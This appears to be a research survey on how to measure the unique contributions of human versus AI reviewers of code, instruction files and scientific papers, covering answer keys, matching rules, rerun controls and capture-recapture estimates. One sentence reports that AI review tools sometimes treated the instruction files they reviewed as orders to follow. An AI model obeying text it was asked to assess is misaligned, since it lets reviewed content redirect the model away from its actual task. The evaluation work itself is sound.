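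Part of this difference could come from the way bugs enter the key. A bug counts as caught by people if it came from a review comment, and as missed if it came from a later report. Users complain about crashes and lost data, but seldom about code that is awkward to maintain. A severe bug that reviewers missed will therefore probably enter the key, while a missed maintainability problem probably won't. This would make people look better at catching maintainability problems than severe bugs, even if they missed the same share of both.

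The study has better evidence about why AI reviewers fail, because the researchers could inspect what each one did. Across six leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the file that contained the bug, but only 56.2% diagnosed it. The models tended to accept what they read as correct. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described its intended behavior. In another task, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

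The odds that AI reviewers detected a bug were also 2.6 times as high when the diff alone revealed it. This helps explain why performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private repositories, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public tasks.

However, adjusting for visibility removes only a fifth of the gap. The study suggests that part of the rest arises because reviewing the private code requires knowledge of the company's products. Models may also have seen some of the public projects, including the later fixes, during training, which would inflate their scores on public code. They certainly did not see the private code. In either case, human reviewers may add more on private code than the 10 points they add on public code, provided the company's own reviewers have the knowledge that the models lack.

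### Reviews of instruction files

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* reports much worse results for AI reviewers. It covers instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which list the commands a coding agent should run, the conventions it should follow and the files it should leave alone. A compiler or test suite can't check whether such an instruction is true or worth having, so review is the main safeguard.

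The researchers collected 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files and read the reviewers' comments without knowing who had written them. Among the human comments, 1,987 raised a substantive concern. Two coders checked each concern against the project, the discussion and what the pull request's author did next, and rejected 25. They could reconstruct the original state of the project for 1,912 of the remaining concerns, across 446 pull requests.

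Three AI reviewers then examined those pull requests with access to the whole repository. Codex, running on GPT-5.5, raised 1.3% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised 3.2%, and OpenCode, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, raised 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%.

The study's own results cast doubt on its claim that this is a ceiling set by the task rather than by any one model. Together, the three products raised nearly twice as many concerns as the best one alone, and only three of the 1,912 concerns appeared in all three reviews. The total was still rising quickly as products were added. Each product also ran only once, so nobody knows how many more concerns a second run would have raised.

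The missed concerns were substantive. Where the outcome was on record, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed and on 55% of the ones that the AI reviewers raised. The 71% partly reflects how the concerns were coded, because the coders treated an author's action as evidence that a concern was valid. But that applies to both groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference.

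The 109 cases out of 139 in which a person caught what the AI reviewer had missed come from past GitHub reviews. The study does not report how many times the AI reviewer raised a valid concern that the person had missed, and that number could be large. AI reviewers wrote 2,042 comments, of which 57.4%, or about 1,170, raised a substantive concern. None of these were included in the key. Formatting made up 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments but 2.8% of people's.

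The researchers also did not ask a second person to review the same files from scratch. Without that baseline, the 3.9% figure is hard to interpret, since even two human reviewers of the same research paper share only about a quarter of their points. Many of the concerns here also depend on what one maintainer wants. For example, a maintainer of the Quarkus project asked whether the team wanted AI systems to use a particular build feature at all, a question another maintainer might not have raised.

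An answer key mined from real projects can also go out of date. In one case, a person confirmed that Java 21 was the latest long-term-support release, but Codex and Claude Code both gave the author Java 25 as the answer. The study counts this as a fabrication. But Java 25 was released with long-term support in September 2025, so the two models may have checked an old file against newer facts.

### Why the two studies differ so widely

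The gap comes mostly from which human comments the researchers kept. The choice of model doesn't explain it, because GPT-5.5 found 63.3% of the bugs that people caught before merging in CRBugBench and was also the model behind Codex, which raised 1.3% of the concerns about instruction files. The source of the answer keys doesn't explain it either, because both keys consist of comments by human reviewers.

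| Answer key | What it contains | People's score | AI reviewers' recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-file study | Nearly all substantive human concerns | 100% | 1.3–3.9% |
| c-CRAB | Human concerns about code that a test can check | 100% | 20.1–32.1% |
| CRBugBench, before merging | Human comments about bugs | 100% | 43.0–79.6% |
| CRBugBench, surfaced later | Bugs from later reports | 0% | 23.0–64.2% |

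CRBugBench kept about 10% of its sampled review threads. The instruction-file study kept almost 99% of its substantive concerns, including 648 about missing content and 98 about whether a rule should exist. Two competent reviewers of the same code can be expected to agree on whether something is a bug, but they may each suggest a different addition to an instruction file because the possible additions are unlimited.

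CRBugBench measures whether a reviewer's top five findings include one known bug, while the instruction-file study measures the share of concerns the reviewer raises, out of an average of 4.3 per pull request. The study's two human judges had to support each match with a verbatim quotation from the AI's review, although the AI could word the concern differently or propose another fix.

The study's own explanation is that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to matters of judgement, but the category counts only partly support this. The AI reviewers almost never raised questions of judgement, and made only one of the 146 complaints that a rule was trivial. But they also missed most of the problems that they could check. They raised between 3% and 5% of the factual errors and between 4% and 7% of the commands or links that wouldn't work. Formatting is the subject that AI reviewers on GitHub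 comment on most, yet of 76 human concerns about it, OpenCode raised two and the others none.

Spotting a typing error takes little judgement, so the AI reviewers probably missed them because they were looking at something else. About a third of the Codex reviews were shorter than 600 characters and never engaged with the instructions. In the full collection, 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, usually code, and a general review tool may well use its few comments on those. The tools may also have treated the instruction file as orders to follow, as the researchers saw in several cases. A reviewer with a prompt written for these files might do much better, but the study didn't test one.

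The 1.3% to 3.9% range is therefore good evidence that a standard AI review won't replace maintainers' comments on instruction files, but weak evidence about what the models could find if someone asked them to look.

### Whether human review still provides assurance

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper with no new data, argues that human review of code is no longer a necessary part of quality control. Monperrus's strongest claim is that human review of AI-written code gives "no genuine assurance". An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error. The error is hard to spot by reading the diff, and thorough checking takes too much effort, so the reviewer approves the change because it looks fine and the tests pass. Monperrus adds that agents write code faster than people can review it, which makes reviewers hurry even more.

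Monperrus proposes that a separate agent review the code. People would step in only when that agent is unsure or when the change is risky, involves a new architecture or falls under regulations that require a named person to be responsible. Most features, bug fixes and refactorings would go through without a human reviewer.

There is good evidence that human review often doesn't happen. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers are leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code in open-source repositories for AI research and development. In the instruction-file study, 71.9% of changes received no substantive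 review, and 18.9% of the human comments were bare approvals.

But human review can be useful when it happens. In CRBugBench, people who commented caught bugs that Opus 5 missed, about 10% of the total. The tasks date back to 2015 and include many changes from before coding agents existed, so they don't directly test claims about AI-written code. The 139 pull requests with AI-written instruction files are more relevant. In those, people usually caught something that the AI reviewer had missed, which is evidence against the idea that people approve AI-written work without checking it. But instruction files are short and in plain English, and people may do worse with hundreds of lines of generated code.

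Monperrus also argues that as agents improve, there are fewer bugs that only a person would catch. CRBugBench supports this, since their share fell from 20.5% with Opus 4.6 to 10.2% with Opus 5. Whether catching that 10% justifies the cost of human review depends on how much a missed bug and a reviewer's time cost. Monperrus says that mandatory human review is no longer worth it, but doesn't calculate either cost.

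The proposal to call in a person when an agent is unsure works only if agents are unsure about the bugs they miss. In the Selenium task, every model approved the faulty code. On one instruction file, OpenCode praised a folder structure that the human reviewer had criticized for referring to a directory that didn't exist. Neither case would have reached a person under this rule. Requiring several agents to agree, as Monperrus suggests, would not have caught the Selenium bug either.

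Bug fixes are also an odd choice for the list of routine changes. In CRBugBench, an AI reviewer's odds of finding a bug in a pull request were about half as high when the pull request was meant to fix another bug as when it added a feature. The researchers suggest that the reviewer focuses on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what it might break.

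## Deciding whether two reviewers raised the same concern

Researchers can compare each comment with a known flaw when the errors were planted or the bugs confirmed, but in open-ended review, such as a referee's report on a paper, they have to compare the comments with each other. Reviewers rarely use the same words, so the number of unique catches depends on how similar two comments must be to count as the same concern.

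### Four matching rules

Suppose a paper on a new painkiller says that the researchers excluded 12 patients who left the trial early, and that pain scores fell by 2.1 points. The stronger reviewer comments that these patients probably left because the drug wasn't working, so excluding them makes it look better than it is. The weaker reviewer's comment on the same passage makes three points:

- The fall in pain scores needs a margin of error.
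- The paper should say how many of the 12 patients were taking the drug.
- Excluding these patients makes the drug look worse than it is, because they probably left once their pain had gone.

| Two points match if they share | Weaker reviewer's points that match | Points only the weaker reviewer raised |
|---|---|---|
| the same location (the passage) | all three | 0 |
| the same target (the exclusion) | second and third | 1 |
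| the same criticism (the exclusion distorts the result) | third | 2 |
| the same criticism in the same direction | none | 3 |

The strictest rule counts two claims about the drug as different concerns when they can't both be right. Under every rule, an unmatched point is only a possible unique catch until someone checks that the flaw is real.

The choice of rule matters just as much with real reviews. In the *Nature*-family study, Kim and colleagues compared three AI reviewers with the human reviewers of the same papers. Together, the AI reviewers commented on the same target as 83.0% of the human points, but made the same criticism as only 46.3%. The share of points that only people raised is therefore 17% if a match requires only the same target, and 54% if it requires the same criticism.

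### How people and AI judges match comments

The first step is to divide each review into single points. Kim and colleagues did this by hand, following the reviewers' own bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. They then distinguished the target of each point, the criticism and the evidence, and counted two points as similar if the target and the criticism were both the same. If two reviewers both say that Figure 2 lacks error bars, their points are similar even if they cite different sentences as evidence. If one of them objects to the color scheme instead, the points share only the target and don't count as similar.

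Comparing every point with every other point about the same paper produced about 65,000 pairs, too many to read, so GPT-5.4 did the matching. Kim and colleagues checked it against 164 pairs they had labelled by hand, partly from the scientists' notes on which AI points no other reviewer had made. GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others (3.2%), so it agreed with the labels on 92.7% of pairs overall. Five other language models did about as well. Methods that compare numerical representations of the two texts agreed with the labels on only 77% to 81% of pairs.

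A few false matches matter a lot when true matches are rare. Kim and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction from medical screening:

true share = (reported share − false-match rate) / (detection rate − false-match rate)

GPT-5.4 classified 7.5% of human–AI pairs as similar, so the corrected share is (7.5 − 3.2) / (87.1 − 3.2), or 5.1%. For pairs of human reviewers, the correction lowers the share from 6.0% to 3.4%, so about half of those matches were probably false. The labelled set contained no human–human pairs, so this correction assumes that their false-match rate is also 3.2%. If it were 6%, the corrected share would be zero.

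Nguyen and colleagues required a comment to match a planted error in both location and explanation. They used 58 of the errors to test how much the location test mattered. When they loosened it, the number of comment-error pairs that passed rose from 138 to 377, but errors counted as found rose only from 25 to 27. In nearly all the extra pairs, the comment was about the right area of the paper but not the right error.

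### How often two reviewers make the same point

Kim and colleagues chose papers with public reviews and a public pre-review manuscript. They gave that manuscript, along with any supplementary files and code, to AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could search the web, but not the publisher's sites, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews. The table shows how the points in two reviews of the same paper compared.

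| Pair of reviewers | Different target | Same target, different criticism | Same criticism, different evidence | Same criticism, same evidence | Similar (last two combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 88.3% | 8.4% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Human and AI | 80.1% | 14.8% | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Two AI models | 58.9% | 20.2% | 17.9% | 3.1% | 20.9% |

The combined figures can differ slightly from the sum of the two columns because of rounding. The 95% confidence intervals for two humans (0 to 7.7%) and for a human and an AI (0.3% to 9.0%) overlap almost completely, while the interval for two AI models (16.2% to 25.4%) is well above both.

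These are percentages of pairs, so even identical reviews would score far below 100%. If two reviews made the same nine points, each point would match only one of the nine in the other review, and 9 of the 81 pairs (11%) would be similar. Two identical reviews with four points each would reach 25%. Human reviews in the study averaged 8.8 points and AI reviews 4.2, so part of the sixfold gap between human pairs and AI pairs comes from AI reviews making fewer points.

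AI reviewers clearly repeat each other more than people do, but not six times as much. Counting points instead of pairs gives a smaller gap. In 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews, 45% of the human points had no counterpart in the other two human reviews, while 24% of the AI points had none in the other two AI reviews. The 45% is probably too low, because longer reviews give each point more chances of a false match.

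Even two official referees of the same manuscript share only about a quarter of their points, and equally skilled referees could overlap this little by chance. Suppose there are 30 points worth making about a paper, and two equally good reviewers each pick 8 at random. On average, they will have about two points in common, or 27% of each list.

Low overlap is therefore normal in open-ended review. A low figure, like the one in the instruction-file study, shows that two reviewers have complementary abilities only if the points that just one of them made are also valid and important.

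### How the scientists rated the points

Besides rating each point's correctness, importance (from 0 to 2) and evidence, the scientists picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance of correct points | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
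| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more important on average, partly because the AI reviewers were told to report only significant issues, whereas the human reviews also included minor requests. The best human reviewers made 544 points that met all three standards, about twice GPT-5.2's 259 (counting a point twice if two scientists approved it).

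About 26% of the AI reviewers' points matched no point in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these unmatched points correct, about the same as for AI points that people had also raised (84.4%). Among the correct points, 57.6% of the unmatched ones received the top importance rating, compared with 63.5% of the matched ones. The scientists judged that 48.1% of the unmatched points met all three standards, which is about one in eight of all AI points.

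Of the human points that met all three standards, 59.2% also appeared in at least one of the three AI reviews, and about 41% appeared in none. These unmatched points are much better evidence than the low overlap that human reviewers add something, although the five-point cap on AI reviews may explain why some were missed.

### Replacing one human reviewer with an AI

For the same 53 papers, Kim and colleagues worked out what feedback authors would receive from panels with different mixes of reviewers. They counted the points that met all three standards and that nobody else on the panel had made.

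| Panel | Points per paper | Points made by only one reviewer | Of these, points that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with an AI hardly changes the panel's diversity. The reviewed paper's authors get the same number of good points that only one reviewer made, and have fewer points to read. The all-AI panel did poorly, which Kim and colleagues attribute to overlap between AI reviewers, but the AI reviews were also half as long. Good points that only one reviewer made were almost the same share of everything the panel wrote with three AIs (14.2%) as with three humans (15.1%). Longer AI reviews might therefore close some of the gap, unless the added points also overlapped.

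### Overlap in student data analyses

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda et al., 2026) compares human and AI reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course. The students fitted models in which a hidden process, such as the spread of an infection, produces the observed data. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor assessed their reviews, added comments and combined everything into a single list. Four AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, then reviewed the same reports and code, making at most 15 points each.

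Their main measure is called human overlap:

human overlap = 1 − E / N

N is the number of issues on the human list, and E is the number of those issues that the AI agent didn't raise. If the human list has nine issues and the agent misses six, the human overlap is 33%. This is the agent's recall, with the human list as the answer key. The four agents averaged between 32.3% and 36.3%, with no clear difference between them (p = 0.36). The instructions changed which problems the agents reported, but apparently not how many of the human reviewers' points they matched.

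It is hard to say whether 36% is low, because the individual student reviews aren't public and Lee and colleagues don't report how well one student's review matches the others. The human list also combines the work of several people, so one student working alone would probably have missed much of it too.

AI agents also did the matching. The researchers found 75% of the matches clearly correct and 7.4% incorrect, and considered the rest open to dispute. Decisions that two points don't match can be just as debatable. In one project on an epidemic, the code linked reported cases to the number of people currently infected instead of the number newly infected. All four AI reviewers identified this error. The human reviewers only suspected one of its symptoms, that the model treated noise incorrectly. The matching agent recorded two separate issues, one raised only by people and the other only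 by the AI reviewers. Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable, but a judge who accepted a symptom as a match would have recorded a single issue raised by both groups.

Across all projects, people raised 271 issues that all four agents missed. Claude classified most of them as concerning the report's argument (29%), the interpretation of statistical results (28%) or the presentation (22%). Since the instructor had vetted the human list, most of these issues are probably real. The agents each made about 9 to 13 points per project that weren't on the human list. Lee and colleagues confirmed several serious bugs among these by inspecting the code, but they did not check every point, so the number of valid ones is unknown.

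### Comments on the same paragraph

Location is the easiest rule to automate. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to 70 machine-learning papers, comparing the paragraphs that the official human reviewers commented on with those that any of three AI systems commented on. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of paragraphs both sides commented on divided by the number at least one side commented on. The index ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

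On average, 7.16 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both people and AI systems, 9.03 from people only and 14.67 from AI systems only. Dividing 7.16 by the total of 30.86 gives 0.23, and the average of the papers' individual indices is 0.230. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people and AI systems are complementary.

The AI systems commented on 44% of the paragraphs that people had commented on (7.16 of 16.19). The index is lower, at 0.230, because the AI systems commented on more paragraphs than people did. Even if they had commented on all 16.19, the index would have been only about 0.74. The study also didn't compare two groups of human reviewers, so 0.230 doesn't show that people differ more from AI systems than from each other.

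The location rule counts two comments on the same paragraph as agreement even when they have nothing else in common. In one such case, a human reviewer asked how efficient a method was compared with its alternatives, while an AI system pointed out a grammatical mistake. The rule can also miss real agreement, because a concern about the whole paper, such as a lack of novelty, has no obvious location. People wrote 80% of the comments about the whole paper but only 39% of all comments, so the rule is especially unreliable for concerns that come mostly from people.

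### Judging findings that nobody else raised

If a finding isn't in the answer key or the other reviews, an expert has to check it against the work itself. The scientists in the *Nature*-family study answered three questions in a fixed order. They first decided whether the main point was correct and clearly stated, and rejected it if they had any doubt. They then rated the importance of the correct points, and judged the evidence only for those that were at least marginally important. This order prevents a false claim from earning credit for raising an important subject.

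Some AI comments were wrong or irrelevant for reasons a non-expert could easily miss. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the scientist found the correction in the manuscript. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle-physics paper left out details needed to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but the scientist called the comment irrelevant because physicists at CERN normally keep such information within the collaboration. Someone counting unmatched comments could mistake either one for a valuable catch that other reviewers missed.

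Experts also disagree with each other. A second scientist rated 908 of the points and agreed with the first on whether a point was correct in 85.8% of cases, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement because most points were correct. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. The two scientists agreed on importance in 59.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.31. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for importance. By either measure, one expert's opinion is a weak basis for calling a finding important, so a study with only a handful of unique catches needs more than one rater.

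Ratings may also be biased if the experts know who wrote each comment. The rating sheets identified the AI reviewers, whose points also had a distinctive format with quotations and commentary. A scientist who distrusts AI might reject its points too readily, while one impressed by the detailed evidence might overlook mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not measure this effect, which could have favoured either the AI or the human reviewers.

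The comparison between matched and unmatched AI points is safer, because AI reviewers wrote both groups. But the scientists saw all the reviews of a paper, and may have found a point more convincing if another reviewer had also made it. That would make the unmatched points look worse than they are.

Researchers can reduce these biases by removing the labels, rewriting all points in the same format and showing them to the raters one at a time. Raters may still recognize the author from the content, for instance if a comment cites a line of code that few human referees would have read. Researchers can test for this by asking the raters to guess who wrote each point.

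## Telling a real contribution from a lucky second look

Even when experts confirm that a flaw is real and that only the weaker reviewer reported it, the stronger reviewer might have found it on another attempt. Language models write a different review each time they run, and people notice different things when they check the same work twice. A count of unique catches from one run of each reviewer therefore includes some that are due to luck rather than skill.

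### Why a second attempt finds something new

In the earlier example of 100 flaws, the stronger reviewer found 70 and the weaker reviewer found 40, including 8 that the stronger one missed. Suppose the stronger reviewer finds 60 of the flaws on every run, never finds another 20, and has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining 20. On average, one run then finds 70 flaws and misses 10 that the reviewer could have found. A second run by the same reviewer finds half of those 10 on average, so it adds 5 flaws.

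Suppose 5 of the weaker reviewer's 8 unique catches are flaws the stronger reviewer finds half the time, and the other 3 are flaws it never finds. Several more runs of the stronger reviewer will find those 5, so the weaker reviewer's lasting contribution is 3.

| Runs of the stronger reviewer | Flaws it finds | Flaws only the weaker reviewer finds | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| 2 | 75 | 5.5 | 80.5 |
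| 3 | 77.5 | 4.3 | 81.8 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 3.6 | 82.4 |
| Many | 80 | 3 | 83 |

The weaker reviewer can be lucky too, and might miss some of those 3 flaws next time. Running both reviewers several times and averaging the counts gives a fairer comparison than one run of each.

### The repeat-run control

A repeat-run control measures how much of a weaker reviewer's contribution the stronger reviewer could have supplied. Researchers run the stronger reviewer again on the same items, with the same instructions and settings, but without its earlier findings. They match and check the new findings the same way as the old ones. Then they count how many of the flaws that only the weaker reviewer caught turn up in the reruns, and how many flaws the reruns add in total to the stronger reviewer's first run. They need to fix the number of reruns in advance and report it, because each extra run can recover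 more of the weaker reviewer's catches.

The equal-cost version spends the same money on extra runs of the stronger reviewer instead of on the weaker one. If the weaker reviewer in the table costs as much as one run of the stronger, adding it is better, because it brings the union to 78 and a rerun brings it only to 75. If it costs as much as three runs, three reruns are better, because they bring the union to 78.8.

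Human reviewers are expensive by this standard. In CRBugBench, the benchmark from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, one review by Claude Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average. At $100 an hour, half an hour of an engineer's time would pay for about 17 such reviews. To contribute more than those reviews, the engineer would have to find flaws that the model almost never finds, though reading 17 reviews also takes someone's time.

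A person can't repeat a review from scratch in the same way, because people remember the work. The closest equivalent is a second person with similar skills, and OpenAI's critic-model study included a comparison with a second rater.

### Ten runs of one model on the same code

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same reviews often enough to show how much luck matters. It took 20 open-source projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and were fixed by maintainers over the next 18 months. AI agents then audited each project in full, a few files per session, without access to the later history. The best single run, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found 20.8% of the bugs.

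Most models ran once, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, ran ten times at medium effort, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ran five times. Luna's recall was very stable, averaging 7.6% with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. But stable recall isn't evidence that a model keeps finding the same flaws. On average, only 57% of what one Luna run reported also appeared in another, and for Muse Spark the share was 63%.

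Repeated runs also kept producing new findings. The first five Luna runs reported 5,689 different problems and all ten reported 7,472, so the last five runs each added an average of about 360 that no earlier run had mentioned, or roughly one in seven of a run's findings. A new reviewer that joined after the fifth run and contributed 360 new findings would have looked useful, but another Luna run would have added about as many.

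Not all of these findings are real bugs. A panel of AI judges examined 100 findings from each of nine models and confirmed 84% of those that matched no bug in the answer key. A team member graded 180 of the sampled findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43.

Paina and colleagues then sorted the maintainers' bugs by how many of nine Luna runs had found them, holding back the tenth run for comparison. Other models found 5% of the bugs that none of the nine runs had found, and 87% of the bugs that all nine had found. Picking bugs at random within each bug type, at the same overall recall, would have given 12% to 17%. Different models evidently tend to find and miss the same bugs.

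A 5% chance can still produce many catches. An average Luna run finds only about 190 of the 2,457 bugs. If 2,000 bugs had escaped all nine runs, another model would find about 100 of them. Some of those catches would be due to luck, since a tenth Luna run would also find a few. At medium effort, Luna had the lowest recall of the ten models, so the 5% measures what stronger reviewers add to a weaker one. A reviewer weaker than Luna would probably add less.

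#### Agreement with other runs and with maintainers

Luna's findings overlap far more between runs than with the bugs that maintainers fixed. A run recovers 57% of another run's findings but only 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs. Differences in the types of bug reported don't fully explain this gap. When Paina and colleagues compared recall separately for 28 types, a run's recall of another run's findings was 6.3 times its recall of the maintainers' bugs in the median type, and 2.9 times in the type with the lowest ratio.

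Some difference is inevitable, because the flaws a reviewer caught before are by definition ones it can find. In the example of 100 flaws, a second run of the stronger reviewer finds 65 of the 70 flaws from its first run (93%) but only 32 of the weaker reviewer's 40 (80%). Two runs may also share false alarms, which maintainers would never fix. But neither effect makes a ratio of 6.3 look ordinary, and that ratio suggests that more runs of Luna would be a slow way to find what maintainers care about.

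The mix of bug types also differs between the agents' findings and the maintainers' fixes. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the findings and 9.9% of the fixes. Code that failed to handle one supported kind of input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes, and missing entries in lookup tables made up 0.7% and 5.1%. These last two types are omissions, which AI judges also tended to overlook in clinical notes. However, failing to reset a stored value is an omission too, and it made up a larger share of the findings than of the fixes.

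A human reviewer reading the same code might not find the maintainers' bugs, because the maintainers had 18 months, and they and their users ran the software. Of the bugs the maintainers fixed, 10.8% appeared only in a particular environment, such as one operating system, and 3.8% only when a person looked at the output or used the interface. For the agents' findings, those shares were 4.7% and 0.7%. The answer key also has errors; a hand check of 100 of its bugs rejected 12.

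#### What the same money buys

The five Muse Spark runs together found 26.7% of the maintainers' bugs, compared with 15.9% for an average single run. They cost about $820, while a single run of Sol, the best model, cost $1,185 and found 20.8%. Repeated runs of a model with lower recall therefore found more bugs for less money, but they produced 15,233 different findings to read, compared with 8,285 from Sol.

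The same money could pay for higher reasoning effort instead of reruns. At its highest effort, Luna found 17.3% of the bugs in a single run that cost $131, about the price of nine runs at medium effort. An equal-cost control should use whichever option gets the best results from the stronger reviewer, or it will make the weaker one look better than it is.

### More runs or more models

If different models catch different bugs, three reviews from three models should find more bugs than three reviews from one model. CRBugBench tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol. In each version of the test, an agent collected several independent reviews of a code change and merged them into one ranked list, which was again scored on its top five findings. One version used one review each from Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which have similar recall when used alone.

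| Reviewer | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs that surfaced later | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review by Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by Sol | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| Three reviews from different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| One review by Sol, asked to be comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

Averaged over both kinds of bug, three reviews from different models gained 2.5 percentage points over a single review by Sol, while three reviews by Sol gained 3.5 points at almost the same cost. Without that repeat-run control, the 2.5-point gain would look like evidence for mixing models.

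The one-point difference doesn't show that mixing is worse. If the two versions had different outcomes on 15% of the 1,000 public tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* gives no confidence intervals for this comparison.

The merging step also limits what the result can show, because the merging agent may have dropped bugs that only one review mentioned, and those are the unique catches. The mixed version produced slightly shorter lists. A simple union of the reviews might have favored different models, but it would have given developers more to read.

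The last row shows the risk of comparing against a weak baseline. Asking Sol for comprehensive findings did better than either set of three reviews, at a quarter of the cost. The same request made almost no difference to Opus 5, which already writes longer reviews, so the benefit depends on the model. All of these reviewers were AI models, so the comparison can't show whether a person would add more than a rerun.

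### Uncertainty in a small number of catches

A count of unique catches needs a margin of error, and the usual way to get one is to resample the items. In a study of 50 papers, a program draws 50 papers at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and counts the unique catches again. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the counts forms the confidence interval. Each draw has to keep both reviewers' results for the same paper together, because drawing them separately would destroy the overlap that the study measures.

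The units to resample are whole papers or projects, because flaws in the same document tend to be similarly easy or hard to catch. In PROBE, average recall ranged from about 3% in one project to over 40% in others, and the project with 3% supplied 512 of the 2,457 bugs. Treating all the bugs as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. CRBugBench's regression clusters its standard errors by task for a similar reason, since several models reviewed each task.

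Small counts give wide confidence intervals even without clustering. If a weaker reviewer has 8 unique catches among 100 independent flaws, the 95% interval for its headroom runs from 3.5% to 15.2%. For 3 catches, it runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. With no unique catches, resampling always returns zero, so its interval has no width, but the exact interval still reaches 3.6%.

#### The wrong test and the right one

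Researchers often compare two reviewers with McNemar's test, which uses only the flaws that exactly one of them found. In the example, the stronger reviewer has 38 such flaws and the weaker has 8:

(38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 19.6

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the stronger reviewer is clearly better. The weaker reviewer is still useful, because its 8 catches are just as real. If both reviewers had 8 unique catches, the test would show no difference, but the headroom would still be 8%.

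The useful comparison is between the weaker reviewer and a rerun of the stronger one, on the flaws that the first run missed. In the example, the weaker reviewer finds 8 of those and the rerun finds 5 on average, with 2.5 in common, so the weaker reviewer alone adds 5.5 and the rerun alone adds 2.5. An actual experiment might produce 6 and 2, which is far from significant (p = 0.29). The experiment would need about 700 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and most of the planted-error studies have far fewer. They can show that a second reviewer finds something new, but they probably have too few flaws to show that it finds more than a rerun does.

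#### Choosing the best partner

Results are also too optimistic when researchers try many partners for the stronger reviewer and report the best. Suppose ten candidates would each add 5 flaws per 100 on average, and their results vary independently. In a single test on 100 flaws, the best of the ten will appear to add 8 or 9. The same happens when researchers choose among prompts, effort levels or ways of merging reviews. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the partner on one set of items and measuring its contribution on another.

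### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Outside experiments with planted flaws, nobody knows how many flaws a piece of work contains. Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two reviewers. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, trace the idea to ecologists who wanted to count animals. An ecologist catches and marks 70 fish, releases them and later catches 40, of which 32 have marks. Marked fish make up 80% of the second catch, so they probably make up about 80% of the lake, which gives a total of 87.5. With flaws instead of fish, the formula is:

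estimated total = (first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count) / overlap

For the two reviewers in this example, the formula gives an estimate of 70 × 40 / 32 = 87.5 flaws, but there are actually 100. Together the reviewers found 78, so the estimate implies that they missed 9.5, when they missed 22. The formula assumes that reviewers find flaws independently. If they had, they would have shared 28 flaws and the estimate would have been exactly 100. They shared 32 because some flaws are easy for both to find, and this larger overlap lowers the estimate.

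Song's experiment used 150 planted errors, so the formula's estimate can be checked against the true total. The two models found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, which gives an estimate of 102. That estimate implies that the pair missed 17 errors, but they missed 65.

The estimate can also be too high. If two reviewers deliberately look at different parts of the work, they will share few findings, which raises the estimate. A strict matching rule has the same effect. If the judge in the example recognized only 20 of the 32 shared flaws as the same, the estimate would rise to 140. False alarms also inflate it, because each one that only one reviewer raises counts as evidence of undiscovered flaws.

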